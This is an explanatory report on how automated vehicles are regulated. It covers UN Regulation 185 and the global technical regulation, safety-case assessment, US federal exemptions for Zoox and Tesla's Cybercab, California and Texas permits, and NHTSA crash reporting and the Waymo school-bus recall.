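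Sidley notes that the draft GTR set no quantitative performance limits, a large change from UN Regulation 157 and its cut-in formula. Under the new texts, the manufacturer must argue what a competent and careful driver would have achieved, and the assessor must decide whether the argument is convincing. The June amendments did not change this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they were mostly editorial but also changed provisions on fallback and data recording.

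General wording can leave basic terms unsettled. In May, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Experts replied that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They left the definition for a later meeting.

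### Interaction with users

When someone tries to switch on a feature, the system must show immediately whether the feature is on. Otherwise a driver could press the button on a road where the feature is unavailable, assume the car is driving and look away. The system must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it is driving. For features with a fallback user, the texts set rules for the handover, which several countries want to tighten through the October change requests.

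Manufacturers must explain to users how the system works and what its limits are. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that a vehicle's ability to drive itself doesn't show that an ordinary owner will know how to use it safely. An assessor therefore needs evidence from ordinary users as well as from the system's engineers.

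### The safety management system

If a test driver reports that the car hesitates on tram tracks, the company's safety management system should specify who receives the report, who judges how serious the problem is, who can stop a software release and who checks that the fix worked. An auditor can pick a report like this and trace it through the company's records.

The requirements cover development, production, deployment and the period after deployment, with regular internal and external audits. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority or its technical service also checks the company's written safety policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the draft guidance the policy must include the company's safety principles and objectives, the risks of its work over the system's life, its organisational structure, evidence of its commitment to safety and how it involves staff.

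Several proposals in 2026 would make the guidance on these audits less demanding. Under an earlier draft, companies were expected to develop and maintain staff competence through structured training. A July proposal would have auditors focus on whether the company has training plans and keeps them up to date. Another proposal would remove the words "evidence-based" from the description of safety assurance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new wording on training should make audits more consistent, because auditors can easily agree on whether a plan exists, but they would learn less about whether the staff are competent.

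Governments are also discussing who should issue the certificate for the management system. One proposal would require the same authority to issue the certificate and approve the vehicle type, so it would see both the company's processes and the resulting vehicle. Three industry associations objected in September that a manufacturer using authorities in several countries would need two or three approvals of the same management system.

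Software suppliers have a similar problem. If a company sells the same ADS to three carmakers, authorities may have to assess much of the same material three times. In October, the UK and its vehicle approval agency considered letting authorities approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they do with lamps and tyres. But the system's performance depends partly on the vehicle, such as where the carmaker mounts the cameras and how well the brakes work. The UK paper also warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

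### A safety case for one claim

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that are easier to support. For each one, the manufacturer provides evidence and explains why the evidence is sufficient. It should also state its assumptions.

MISRA, a group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, published guidance on such arguments in 2019, but it covered only functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) is broader, with examples from development, manufacture, operation and decommissioning.

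In an invented example, a robotaxi company claims that its vehicle yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings at night. The ODD is a town with street lighting and a top speed of 50 km/h. "Yields" means the vehicle stops before the crossing if someone is on it or about to step onto it.

At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to respond and then brakes gently at 3 m/s², it needs about 7 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking. It must therefore recognise the need to stop at least 39 metres away. The company divides its claim as follows:

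| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows where the crossings are | A survey comparing its map with the streets | The city reports new crossings before opening them |
| It detects pedestrians from 60 metres | Track tests and recordings of night drives | The people in the tests resemble those who use the crossings |
| It recognises who is about to cross | Recorded and simulated encounters | Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones |
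| It stops before the crossing | Braking tests on dry and wet roads | The operator maintains the tyres and brakes |
| It slows down or stops if a sensor fails | Tests with covered and disconnected sensors | The system notices a gradual loss of performance |

An assessor could start with the second assumption. If everyone in the tests was an adult in ordinary clothes, the assessor could ask for a test with a person in a dark coat pushing a wheelchair. Suppose the system detects this person only 20 metres away, and the vehicle travels 7 metres before braking. It must then stop within 13 metres, which requires braking at about 7.4 m/s² and may be impossible on a wet road. The overall claim would then be false, even though the braking tests are still valid.

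The company may also have too little evidence. If it recorded 1,000 suitable encounters without a failure, it could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. A fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a night could still fail to yield to about 30 of them. The company would need far more encounters or strong evidence of another kind.

The argument may also be missing a sub-claim, because none of the five covers a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van until the vehicle is 10 metres away. The company could add a sub-claim that the vehicle slows to 20 km/h when something blocks its view of the crossing. At that speed, it could stop within about 5.5 metres by braking at 6 m/s². The company would then have to show that the system recognises a blocked view.

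The assessor can run confirmatory tests as well as read the documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of guidance proposed by the European Commission, the choice of tests depends on the feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. Some tests may be virtual if the simulation tools are suitable. An assessor who chooses only from the manufacturer's scenarios is unlikely to find a hazard the manufacturer missed, such as the parked van, so the quality of the assessment depends partly on the assessor's knowledge of traffic.

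If one claim fails, the application does not necessarily end. The company can improve the software, collect more evidence or narrow the ODD, for instance by excluding poorly lit crossings.

### Monitoring and reporting

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report and investigate "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). It must use the results of its investigations to update its hazard analysis. For the night-crossing claim, a series of near misses with people in dark clothes should lead the company to revise its safety case before someone is hurt.

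Reportable occurrences include a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. This category does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place, as SAE International pointed out in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A robotaxi that stops on a tram track might therefore not count. In July, the experts postponed further work on cases where the stopping place contributes to a collision.

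The experts are also considering ways to measure risk without waiting for crashes. In October, the European Commission presented a study of two possible indicators, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Time to collision did so about 83 percent of the time, and guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

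These results are encouraging, but they come from human drivers. An ADS may keep generous distances and still make unusual mistakes, such as failing to recognise a fallen motorcyclist. Authorities would need data from automated fleets to know whether the indicators also work for ADSs.

### The data recorder

Every vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Under earlier recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the system would record the time of events such as activation, deactivation, leaving the ODD and starting a fallback. Around a collision, it would also continuously record the vehicle's movement and information from its sensors.

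With such a record, an investigator could see whether the robotaxi detected the pedestrian late or detected them in time but failed to brake. The activation log that Regulation 157 requires would show only whether the system was driving.

The draft GTR required manufacturers to protect the data from tampering, provide it in standard formats and explain how to interpret it. Draft guidance would let people see activation and deactivation data on the vehicle's display but limit access to the timestamps to protect privacy. The UK has asked how long an ADSF-2 feature should keep recording after it leaves its ODD, and the experts have three options to consider.

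### Legal position in December 2026

Regulation 185 is not in force. The June vote approved the text, but the 1958 Agreement then gives governments time to object. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations set a six-month deadline of 30 January 2027. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the parties to the Agreement object. Otherwise, it counts as adopted and enters into force on that date.

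A government that objects will not be bound even if the regulation passes. It can also agree to the text but choose not to apply it from the first day. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) reported in June that the regulation should enter into force in about a month, but the notice rules this out.

GTR 26 binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

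The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) listed both texts for the EU's position at the June vote. The Commission must still add Regulation 185 to the Annex II list for whole-vehicle approval, and set dates if approval under it is to become compulsory. Inside Global Tech expected this soon after the June vote, but the delay with the Level 2 rules suggests that manufacturers may have to wait. Lifting the annual limit on robotaxis would require a separate change.

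Countries will still grant permission to operate separately. In the UK, for example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorisation and operator licensing (Gardner, 2026).

### Why about 90 other regulations changed

Many older vehicle regulations were written for human drivers. A speedometer is of little use without a driver, and rules on the view through the windscreen cannot be applied without a driver's seat to measure it from. Unless these older rules are amended, a robotaxi could satisfy Regulation 185 and still fail them.

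By June, expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The groups had to settle who counts as a user, how to put a vehicle into the right mode for a test, and which rules overlap with what the automated driving system (ADS) already does. The crash-safety experts considered wording that would keep the ordinary rules for a dual-mode car in manual mode and apply special rules when the ADS is active.

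Some work is unfinished, including crash protection for one category of automated vehicle and lamps to show other road users that a vehicle is driving itself. The groups also concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own vehicle categories.

### Arguments and audits, or fixed tests?

The main dispute about the new texts is whether they leave too much to judgement. Supporters argue that fixed tests cannot suit such varied and changing systems, while a safety case requires each manufacturer to address the hazards of its own ODD. The approach also helped countries with different legal systems agree on one set of requirements. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, praised this result in March.

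In its comments on the draft GTR, AAMVA (2026) also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. That is not necessarily an argument against fixed limits, because a performance-based rule can include a number. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157, for example, specifies how well the system must perform and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

Critics can reply that the result will depend on the assessor. One authority might accept the night-crossing case with 1,000 encounters, while another might require more evidence and tests with dark clothing. Other countries applying Regulation 185 would still have to recognise the first authority's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked in January whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities receiving approvals from abroad, and the UK representative replied that they applied only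 to authorities granting approval. Receiving countries may therefore have little ability to check a weak assessment.

In October, the UK raised another concern. Its paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 do not always match the assessment provisions in section 8. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, and some differences in wording cause problems.

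If a requirement has no assessment provision, one authority may demand proof while another accepts a short statement from the manufacturer. A manufacturer could also challenge a refusal based on an assessment provision that has no matching requirement. The UK asked whether governments should keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it, remove it or merge it into the other sections. The next group of experts can propose corrections, but its deadline is January 2029.

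One response to these concerns is the guidance document, which sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. Experts worked through nearly 60 requested changes to it in July. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If Regulation 185 enters into force at the end of January, authorities may receive their first applications before the guidance is final.

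The guidance should help authorities interpret unclear terms, but it deliberately leaves some choices open. A proposed passage on the "competent and careful" driver lets manufacturers use different methods of comparison, or several together, with no method presumed better than the others. Manufacturers must explain their choice so that an assessor can question it, but two manufacturers may still use different standards.

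Governments have also set up implementation workshops, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, which first met on 15 October and will run until November 2028. Officials and industry experts will share their experience of applying the texts and can recommend changes. The workshops cannot overturn an approval, but they could reveal that one authority regularly accepts evidence that others reject, if authorities share enough detail about their decisions.

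Monitoring vehicles on the road could provide a further check. The FIA described the regulations as a beginning rather than the definitive validation of the technology, and called for close monitoring after deployment. If vehicles approved by one authority had more serious incidents than similar vehicles approved elsewhere, other governments would have grounds to question its methods. This evidence would take time to collect, and some of it would come from crashes that injured people.

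In October, the Netherlands proposed relying even more on audits. Manufacturers would have a management system for AI, covering their data, model development, testing and updates. They would not need special AI tests or a new approval each time a model changes. This would suit software that changes often, but an authority would depend on the company's processes to catch a harmful update that a new test might have revealed.

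China's representative said in January that its national rules would build on the draft GTR with more specific provisions. China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the standard, for example, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes as it comes to a stop if the fallback user fails to take over. A country can therefore use the UN approach and still set fixed minimum requirements for situations that every system is likely to face.

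## What must a Level 4 vehicle satisfy in the United States today?

Because no FMVSS tests how an ADS drives, a company can add sensors and a driving computer to an ordinary car and run it as a driverless taxi without federal approval of its driving. Waymo does this with its current robotaxis, which still have steering wheels and pedals.

Federal law bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling anything a car needs to meet a standard, as NHTSA explained in 2019. An installer who switched off the car's stability control to make the new software work could therefore break the law.

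If the company removes the steering wheel and pedals, it faces federal obstacles that have little to do with how well the software drives. It can apply for an exemption or argue that the vehicle complies with the federal standards anyway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has tried both. Tesla is arguing that its Cybercab complies.

### Standards written for a human driver

The federal regulations that NHTSA quoted in 2019 define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. A vehicle without a steering control has no driver under that definition, so some standards become impossible to meet and others hard to interpret.

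The brake pedal is the clearest example. FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The pedal has no use in a vehicle that no human will ever drive, and it may be dangerous. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a passenger could press it by accident and override the ADS.

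Mirrors and displays are more complicated. FMVSS 111 covers rear-view mirrors and reversing cameras, and testers check the camera by placing cylinders behind the car and seeing whether they appear on the driver's screen. An ADS doesn't need a screen, but it must still detect what is behind the vehicle. According to Sidley, NHTSA plans to require a driverless vehicle to detect the cylinders instead. Passengers also use the outside mirrors of a parked car to check for traffic before they open a door, so removing the mirrors may reduce safety even if the ADS doesn't need them.

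The federal lighting standard, FMVSS 108, poses a similar problem with controls. It requires turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel turns back. A vehicle without a steering wheel can cancel its signals by software, but not in the way the standard describes.

In other cases the vehicle might meet the requirement, but nobody can run the test. FMVSS 126, on electronic stability control, assumes that someone is using a steering wheel. In 2019 NHTSA considered six ways around this. Testers could:

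- observe the vehicle in normal operation;
- load a programmed manoeuvre;
- control the vehicle from outside;
- use simulation;
- review technical documents;
- test a similar vehicle that has human controls.

A programmed manoeuvre is easy to repeat, which helps meet the legal requirement for objective tests. It shows what the tyres and brakes can do, but not how the ADS would behave in traffic. A similar vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals is easier to test, but it may differ in weight or brake response time.

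NHTSA hired the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in 2017 to study these problems. The institute searched 81 standards for references to a driver and for tests that depend on human actions, and suggested in four volumes how to adapt them. A standard's inclusion in the research does not mean that it stands in the way of a driverless vehicle, and some of the problems are trivial. FMVSS 110, for instance, requires a placard with tyre information on the "driver's side". In December 2025 NHTSA asked the public whether newer vehicle designs had created problems that the research had missed.

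### How a Part 555 exemption works

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption under 49 CFR Part 555, a set of federal regulations. The underlying statute gives four possible grounds:

1. Compliance would cause a small manufacturer substantial economic hardship.
2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
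3. It would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of complying vehicles.

The exemption must also be in the public interest. Under the fourth ground, the manufacturer compares whole vehicles, so it does not have to replace every missing part with an equivalent. A robotaxi company might argue that its vehicle needs no wipers because nobody has to see through the windscreen.

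NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and then publishes its decision with reasons. An exemption for economic hardship can last up to three years. An exemption on any other ground can last up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. The EU has a similar limit of 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. But in the EU an authority assesses the driving before the manufacturer sells any of them, while the US limit applies because the vehicle doesn't meet standards for parts such as mirrors and pedals.

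NHTSA used to take years to decide exemption requests. The trade newspaper Transport Topics reported that in June 2025 the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, wrote that it expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years". On 30 July 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced an interim final rule that lets it extend an exemption to vehicles the manufacturer built before receiving the exemption. NHTSA also issued new application guidance, on which it is still seeking comments, and said it was reviewing a request from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no driver aboard.

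### Zoox changes course

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, its two benches face each other, and it drives equally well in either direction. In mid-2022, Zoox certified that the vehicle met every applicable FMVSS. NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification in March 2023, according to Gear Live (2026), a technology website. InsideEVs reported that an agency inspection then found "multiple noncompliances".

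Zoox told NHTSA in a letter that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, under a reasonable reading of the standards. It also said that it would not sell the vehicles, and that by keeping the fleet under its own control it could quickly fix any safety problem. That is a fair point about managing risk, but it doesn't affect whether the vehicles had the equipment that the standards require.

NHTSA and Zoox settled the matter without a court ruling. On 6 August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations under its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which had been open only to foreign-built vehicles until that spring. NHTSA closed the investigation, and Zoox had to remove its claims that the vehicle complied with the FMVSS, according to *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles* (Gullapalli, 2025). The exemption covered only the vehicles on an attached list. Zoox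 had told NHTSA that remote assistants would monitor the operation.

Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA (2026) published the application on 11 March, took comments until 10 April and granted the exemption on 30 July. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It exempts the vehicle from parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted it on the fourth ground, overall safety.

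Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes a passage in which NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver. The agency therefore had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. The law requires a comparison with vehicles that meet the FMVSS, and no federal standard covers how those vehicles are driven.

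The exemption's conditions do, however, cover how the vehicles drive. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's system matures. Zoox must also keep reporting data, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson. NHTSA can therefore delay a wider service until it has seen how the vehicles perform.

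Because its vehicle has no steering wheel, Zoox is under closer federal supervision than a company that puts software of the same quality in a car with one, even though the missing wheel is not evidence of how good the software is. Zoox might reasonably call this unfair. For the public, the supervision is one of the few ways a federal agency can set limits on a driverless service before it expands.

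### Tesla's Cybercab goes around the exemption

The Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla certified it under the existing standards without seeking an exemption. It began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla sent out dozens of the cars and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the launch the start of a national service.

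On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the vehicles have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification depended on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. Some concerned the brake pedal, the mirrors and the self-cancelling turn signals. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car. If Tesla had fitted such controls and then removed them, it might have broken the ban on disabling required equipment.

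Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public filing is one sentence stating that the whole file is confidential. As of 6 November, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion, and nobody outside the company and the agency could check Tesla's reasoning.

Tesla also has a commercial reason to avoid an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 Cybercabs a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Musk's plans depend on building millions. At 2,500 a year, Tesla would need 400 years to sell one million.

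Tesla's legal argument would probably be that a requirement meant for drivers cannot apply to a vehicle without a driver. This argument has some merit, because a brake pedal is there to let a driver stop the car, and NHTSA itself now thinks that driverless vehicles should not need a brake pedal.

The wording of FMVSS 135 is a serious problem for this argument. The standard requires a foot control to activate the main brakes, without mentioning a driver. In 2019 NHTSA used this requirement as its first example of a barrier to vehicles without manual controls. In 2026 it proposed removing the requirement, which it would have little reason to do if the requirement already did not apply. When it announced the audit, NHTSA said that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished changing them.

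Zoox's case is a warning for Tesla but not a binding precedent, since no court decided whether Zoox read the standards correctly. NHTSA might conclude that the Cybercab complies, or Tesla might apply for an exemption as Zoox did. If NHTSA finds that the cars do not comply, Tesla could challenge that finding in court. A car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was built, so a new brake standard would help Tesla with later cars but would not by itself make an earlier certificate correct.

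### The 2026 proposals

NHTSA began removing these barriers before the Cybercab appeared. In 2022 it amended 13 crashworthiness standards and added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". The 2026 proposals use this definition to separate vehicles that a person can drive from those that only an ADS can. As of December 2026, they cover these standards:

| FMVSS | Subject | Proposed change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
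|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear position display | No display needed | Proposed in March |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wiping | Remove requirements that serve only a driver | Proposed in March |
| 110 | Tyre placard | Put it on the left if there is no driver's side | Comments closed on 1 May |
| 135 | Brakes | No hand or foot control needed | Proposed on 26 June; comments closed on 26 August |
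| 108 | Lighting | Remove unnecessary manual controls | Announced on 23 October; comments closed on 25 November |

The brake proposal would keep the existing stopping distances but change the procedure for measuring them. It would still require a pedal in cars with both an ADS and manual controls. It would also drop the requirement for a friction-type parking brake, which could give makers of conventional cars more freedom too.

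The lighting proposal has attracted more attention for an optional addition: manufacturers could fit cyan lamps that light up when nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road. A vehicle with this feature would have four to eight steady lamps, mounted at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). A Level 3 car could use them while its system is driving, but a Level 2 car could not, so pedestrians and police could tell the two apart if the manufacturer had installed the lamps. A driverless car without them would still be legal, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*.

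NHTSA plans more changes, including to the standards on controls and displays, mirrors, and stability control. In September it said it had begun work on eight sets of amendments and hoped to finish them in the coming months. Until a final rule takes effect, manufacturers must meet the current standards or obtain an exemption.

None of these amendments tests how well the ADS drives. Under the amended brake standard, a tester could check whether the vehicle stops within the permitted distance once its computer commands the brakes, but not whether the ADS would give that command in time. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* makes the same distinction and says the agency is developing driving requirements separately. The planned cylinder test for FMVSS 111 comes closest because it would check whether the vehicle detects an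 object, but recognising a cylinder behind a vehicle is a very small part of driving.

NHTSA expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it has finished the amendments. A company like Zoox could then certify its vehicle and build as many as it liked, and NHTSA could not use an exemption to impose staged authorisations or extra reporting. If the amendments arrive before a federal driving standard, which seems likely, NHTSA will have less control over these vehicles than it now has over Zoox's.

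There is still a good case for the changes. A pedal that nobody should use does not make a robotaxi safer, and a missing mirror is a poor reason for deciding which companies to supervise. The problem is that they would remove the old barriers before NHTSA has a better basis for supervision.

### What the states control

States decide who may drive on their roads, and they handle registration, insurance, traffic law and local passenger services. Because no federal standard covers how an ADS drives, a state permit may be the only official decision about a vehicle's driving before it enters service.

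California has one of the most demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit:

1. **Testing with a driver.** A trained test driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The company must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, which it also needs for the later permits.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company certifies that the system is at Level 4 or 5, keeps a communication link to the vehicle, tells local authorities about the tests and gives the emergency services a plan for dealing with it.
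3. **Deployment.** The public may use the vehicle. The company must certify that it meets the FMVSS or has an exemption, that it can obey California traffic law within its operational design domain, and that testing has shown it to be safe enough for public roads.

The DMV examines the company's evidence but does not put every system through a standard road test. It can ask for more information, and it can restrict or suspend a permit. In October 2023 it suspended permits held by the robotaxi company Cruise.

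A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission's pilot permits allow free rides, and a company needs a deployment permit to charge fares. When Zoox received its federal exemption, it still needed permits from both California agencies before it could start a paid service there, according to InsideEVs. Zoox planned to begin charging in Las Vegas first, in August.

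California added new duties in 2026. Since 1 July, under a state law passed in 2024, police who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. This closes a gap in enforcement, since an ordinary traffic ticket needs a driver. Vehicles must have a two-way voice link so that emergency workers can speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its vehicles to do so.

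These duties address problems that a braking or lighting standard would never reveal, such as a robotaxi that avoids every collision but may still block a fire engine. Because the duties apply once vehicles are on the road, they add little to the evidence a company must produce before it starts operating.

The DMV's April 2025 draft permit regulations set a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles before a company could move to the next permit. A fleet of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 25 days. The minimum would keep out a company with almost no experience, but 50,000 miles is far too few to show how often a system causes serious injuries.

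Texas requires much less in advance. Since 2017 its law has allowed vehicles to operate without a human driver if they can obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law and the FMVSS, and have registration and insurance. Cities may not add their own rules, so Austin could not require Tesla to pass a local driving test.

A 2025 Texas law added a state authorisation that commercial driverless services have needed since 2026. To get it, a company must declare that its vehicles meet the law's requirements, including that they can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and give the emergency services a plan for handling them. The Texas DMV can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Unlike California, Texas does not take companies through separate stages of supervised and driverless testing.

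Supporters of the Texas approach can argue that companies learn more from real service than from a long application, and that the state can still intervene. The drawback is that Texas relies heavily on the company's own declaration, much as NHTSA does with self-certification. Texas also requires driverless vehicles to comply with the FMVSS, and the main evidence that the Cybercab does is the certificate that NHTSA is now auditing. If NHTSA finds that the car does not comply, Tesla could also have difficulty keeping its permission to operate in Austin.

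## How are faults found and corrected once the vehicles are on the road?

In the United States, no federal authority checks how a driverless vehicle drives before it enters service, so NHTSA has to find faults afterwards. It collects crash reports, opens investigations and oversees recalls. Vehicles rarely have to go to a workshop when their driving software is recalled, because the company can usually update the whole fleet wirelessly.

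### Crash reports

NHTSA requires crash reports under a standing order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to a list of named manufacturers and operators. It covers crashes on public roads if an ADS or a Level 2 system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on what happened:

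- A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deploys. For an ADS, a crash also counts if any vehicle needs towing.
- It has until the 15th of the following month to report other ADS crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. A smaller amount is enough if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

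If a robotaxi scrapes a bollard and does $300 of damage, the company must include the crash in a monthly report. If another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does the same damage, the company doesn't have to report it. It also doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus and narrowly misses a child, because there was no crash.

Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency often did not follow up for several days anyway, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash.

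A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA can refuse, but outsiders would most need these items to work out why the crash happened. Brooks (2026), head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the order allows broad redactions without a reasonable case for confidentiality. He also warned that NHTSA could revoke the order at any time, and supported a bill that would make the reporting permanent and extend it to incidents without a crash.

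A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven, so readers can't compare companies' crash rates from the crash reports alone. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes and another reports 12. If the first drove 30 million miles and the second drove 2 million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 6.

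Dividing the crash counts by mileage would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because city-centre miles involve more junctions and pedestrians than freeway miles. The counts also include crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary robotaxi. With Level 2 cars, better monitoring can make a manufacturer look worse, because one whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints.

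NHTSA acknowledges that, in some of the older data, companies classified some Level 2 systems as ADSs and some ADSs as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the records. The reports are more useful for finding crashes that deserve a closer look, which is NHTSA's main use for them.

### From investigation to recall

NHTSA's defects office can open a preliminary evaluation because of crash reports, complaints or even a news story. It sends the company a formal request for information and may then do a more detailed engineering analysis. Companies usually recall their vehicles before NHTSA makes a formal defect finding.

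In a defect investigation, NHTSA can consider questions that would be hard to write into an objective federal standard. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. But a company may learn what NHTSA considers appropriate only after someone has been hurt.

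### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, in most places even when approaching from the opposite direction. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its ADS predicted the behaviour of other road users, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to the new predictions interacting with a design meant to keep its vehicles from holding up buses. A vehicle that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

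Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus and past its extended stop arm, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

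Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, had by then started its own count of violations. It documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. The Robot Report noted that five of these came after Waymo said it had updated the software, although some vehicles may not yet have received the update.

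Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall report, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

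The recall therefore recorded a repair that Waymo had already finished. It still had a legal purpose, because it let NHTSA later examine whether the repair had worked.

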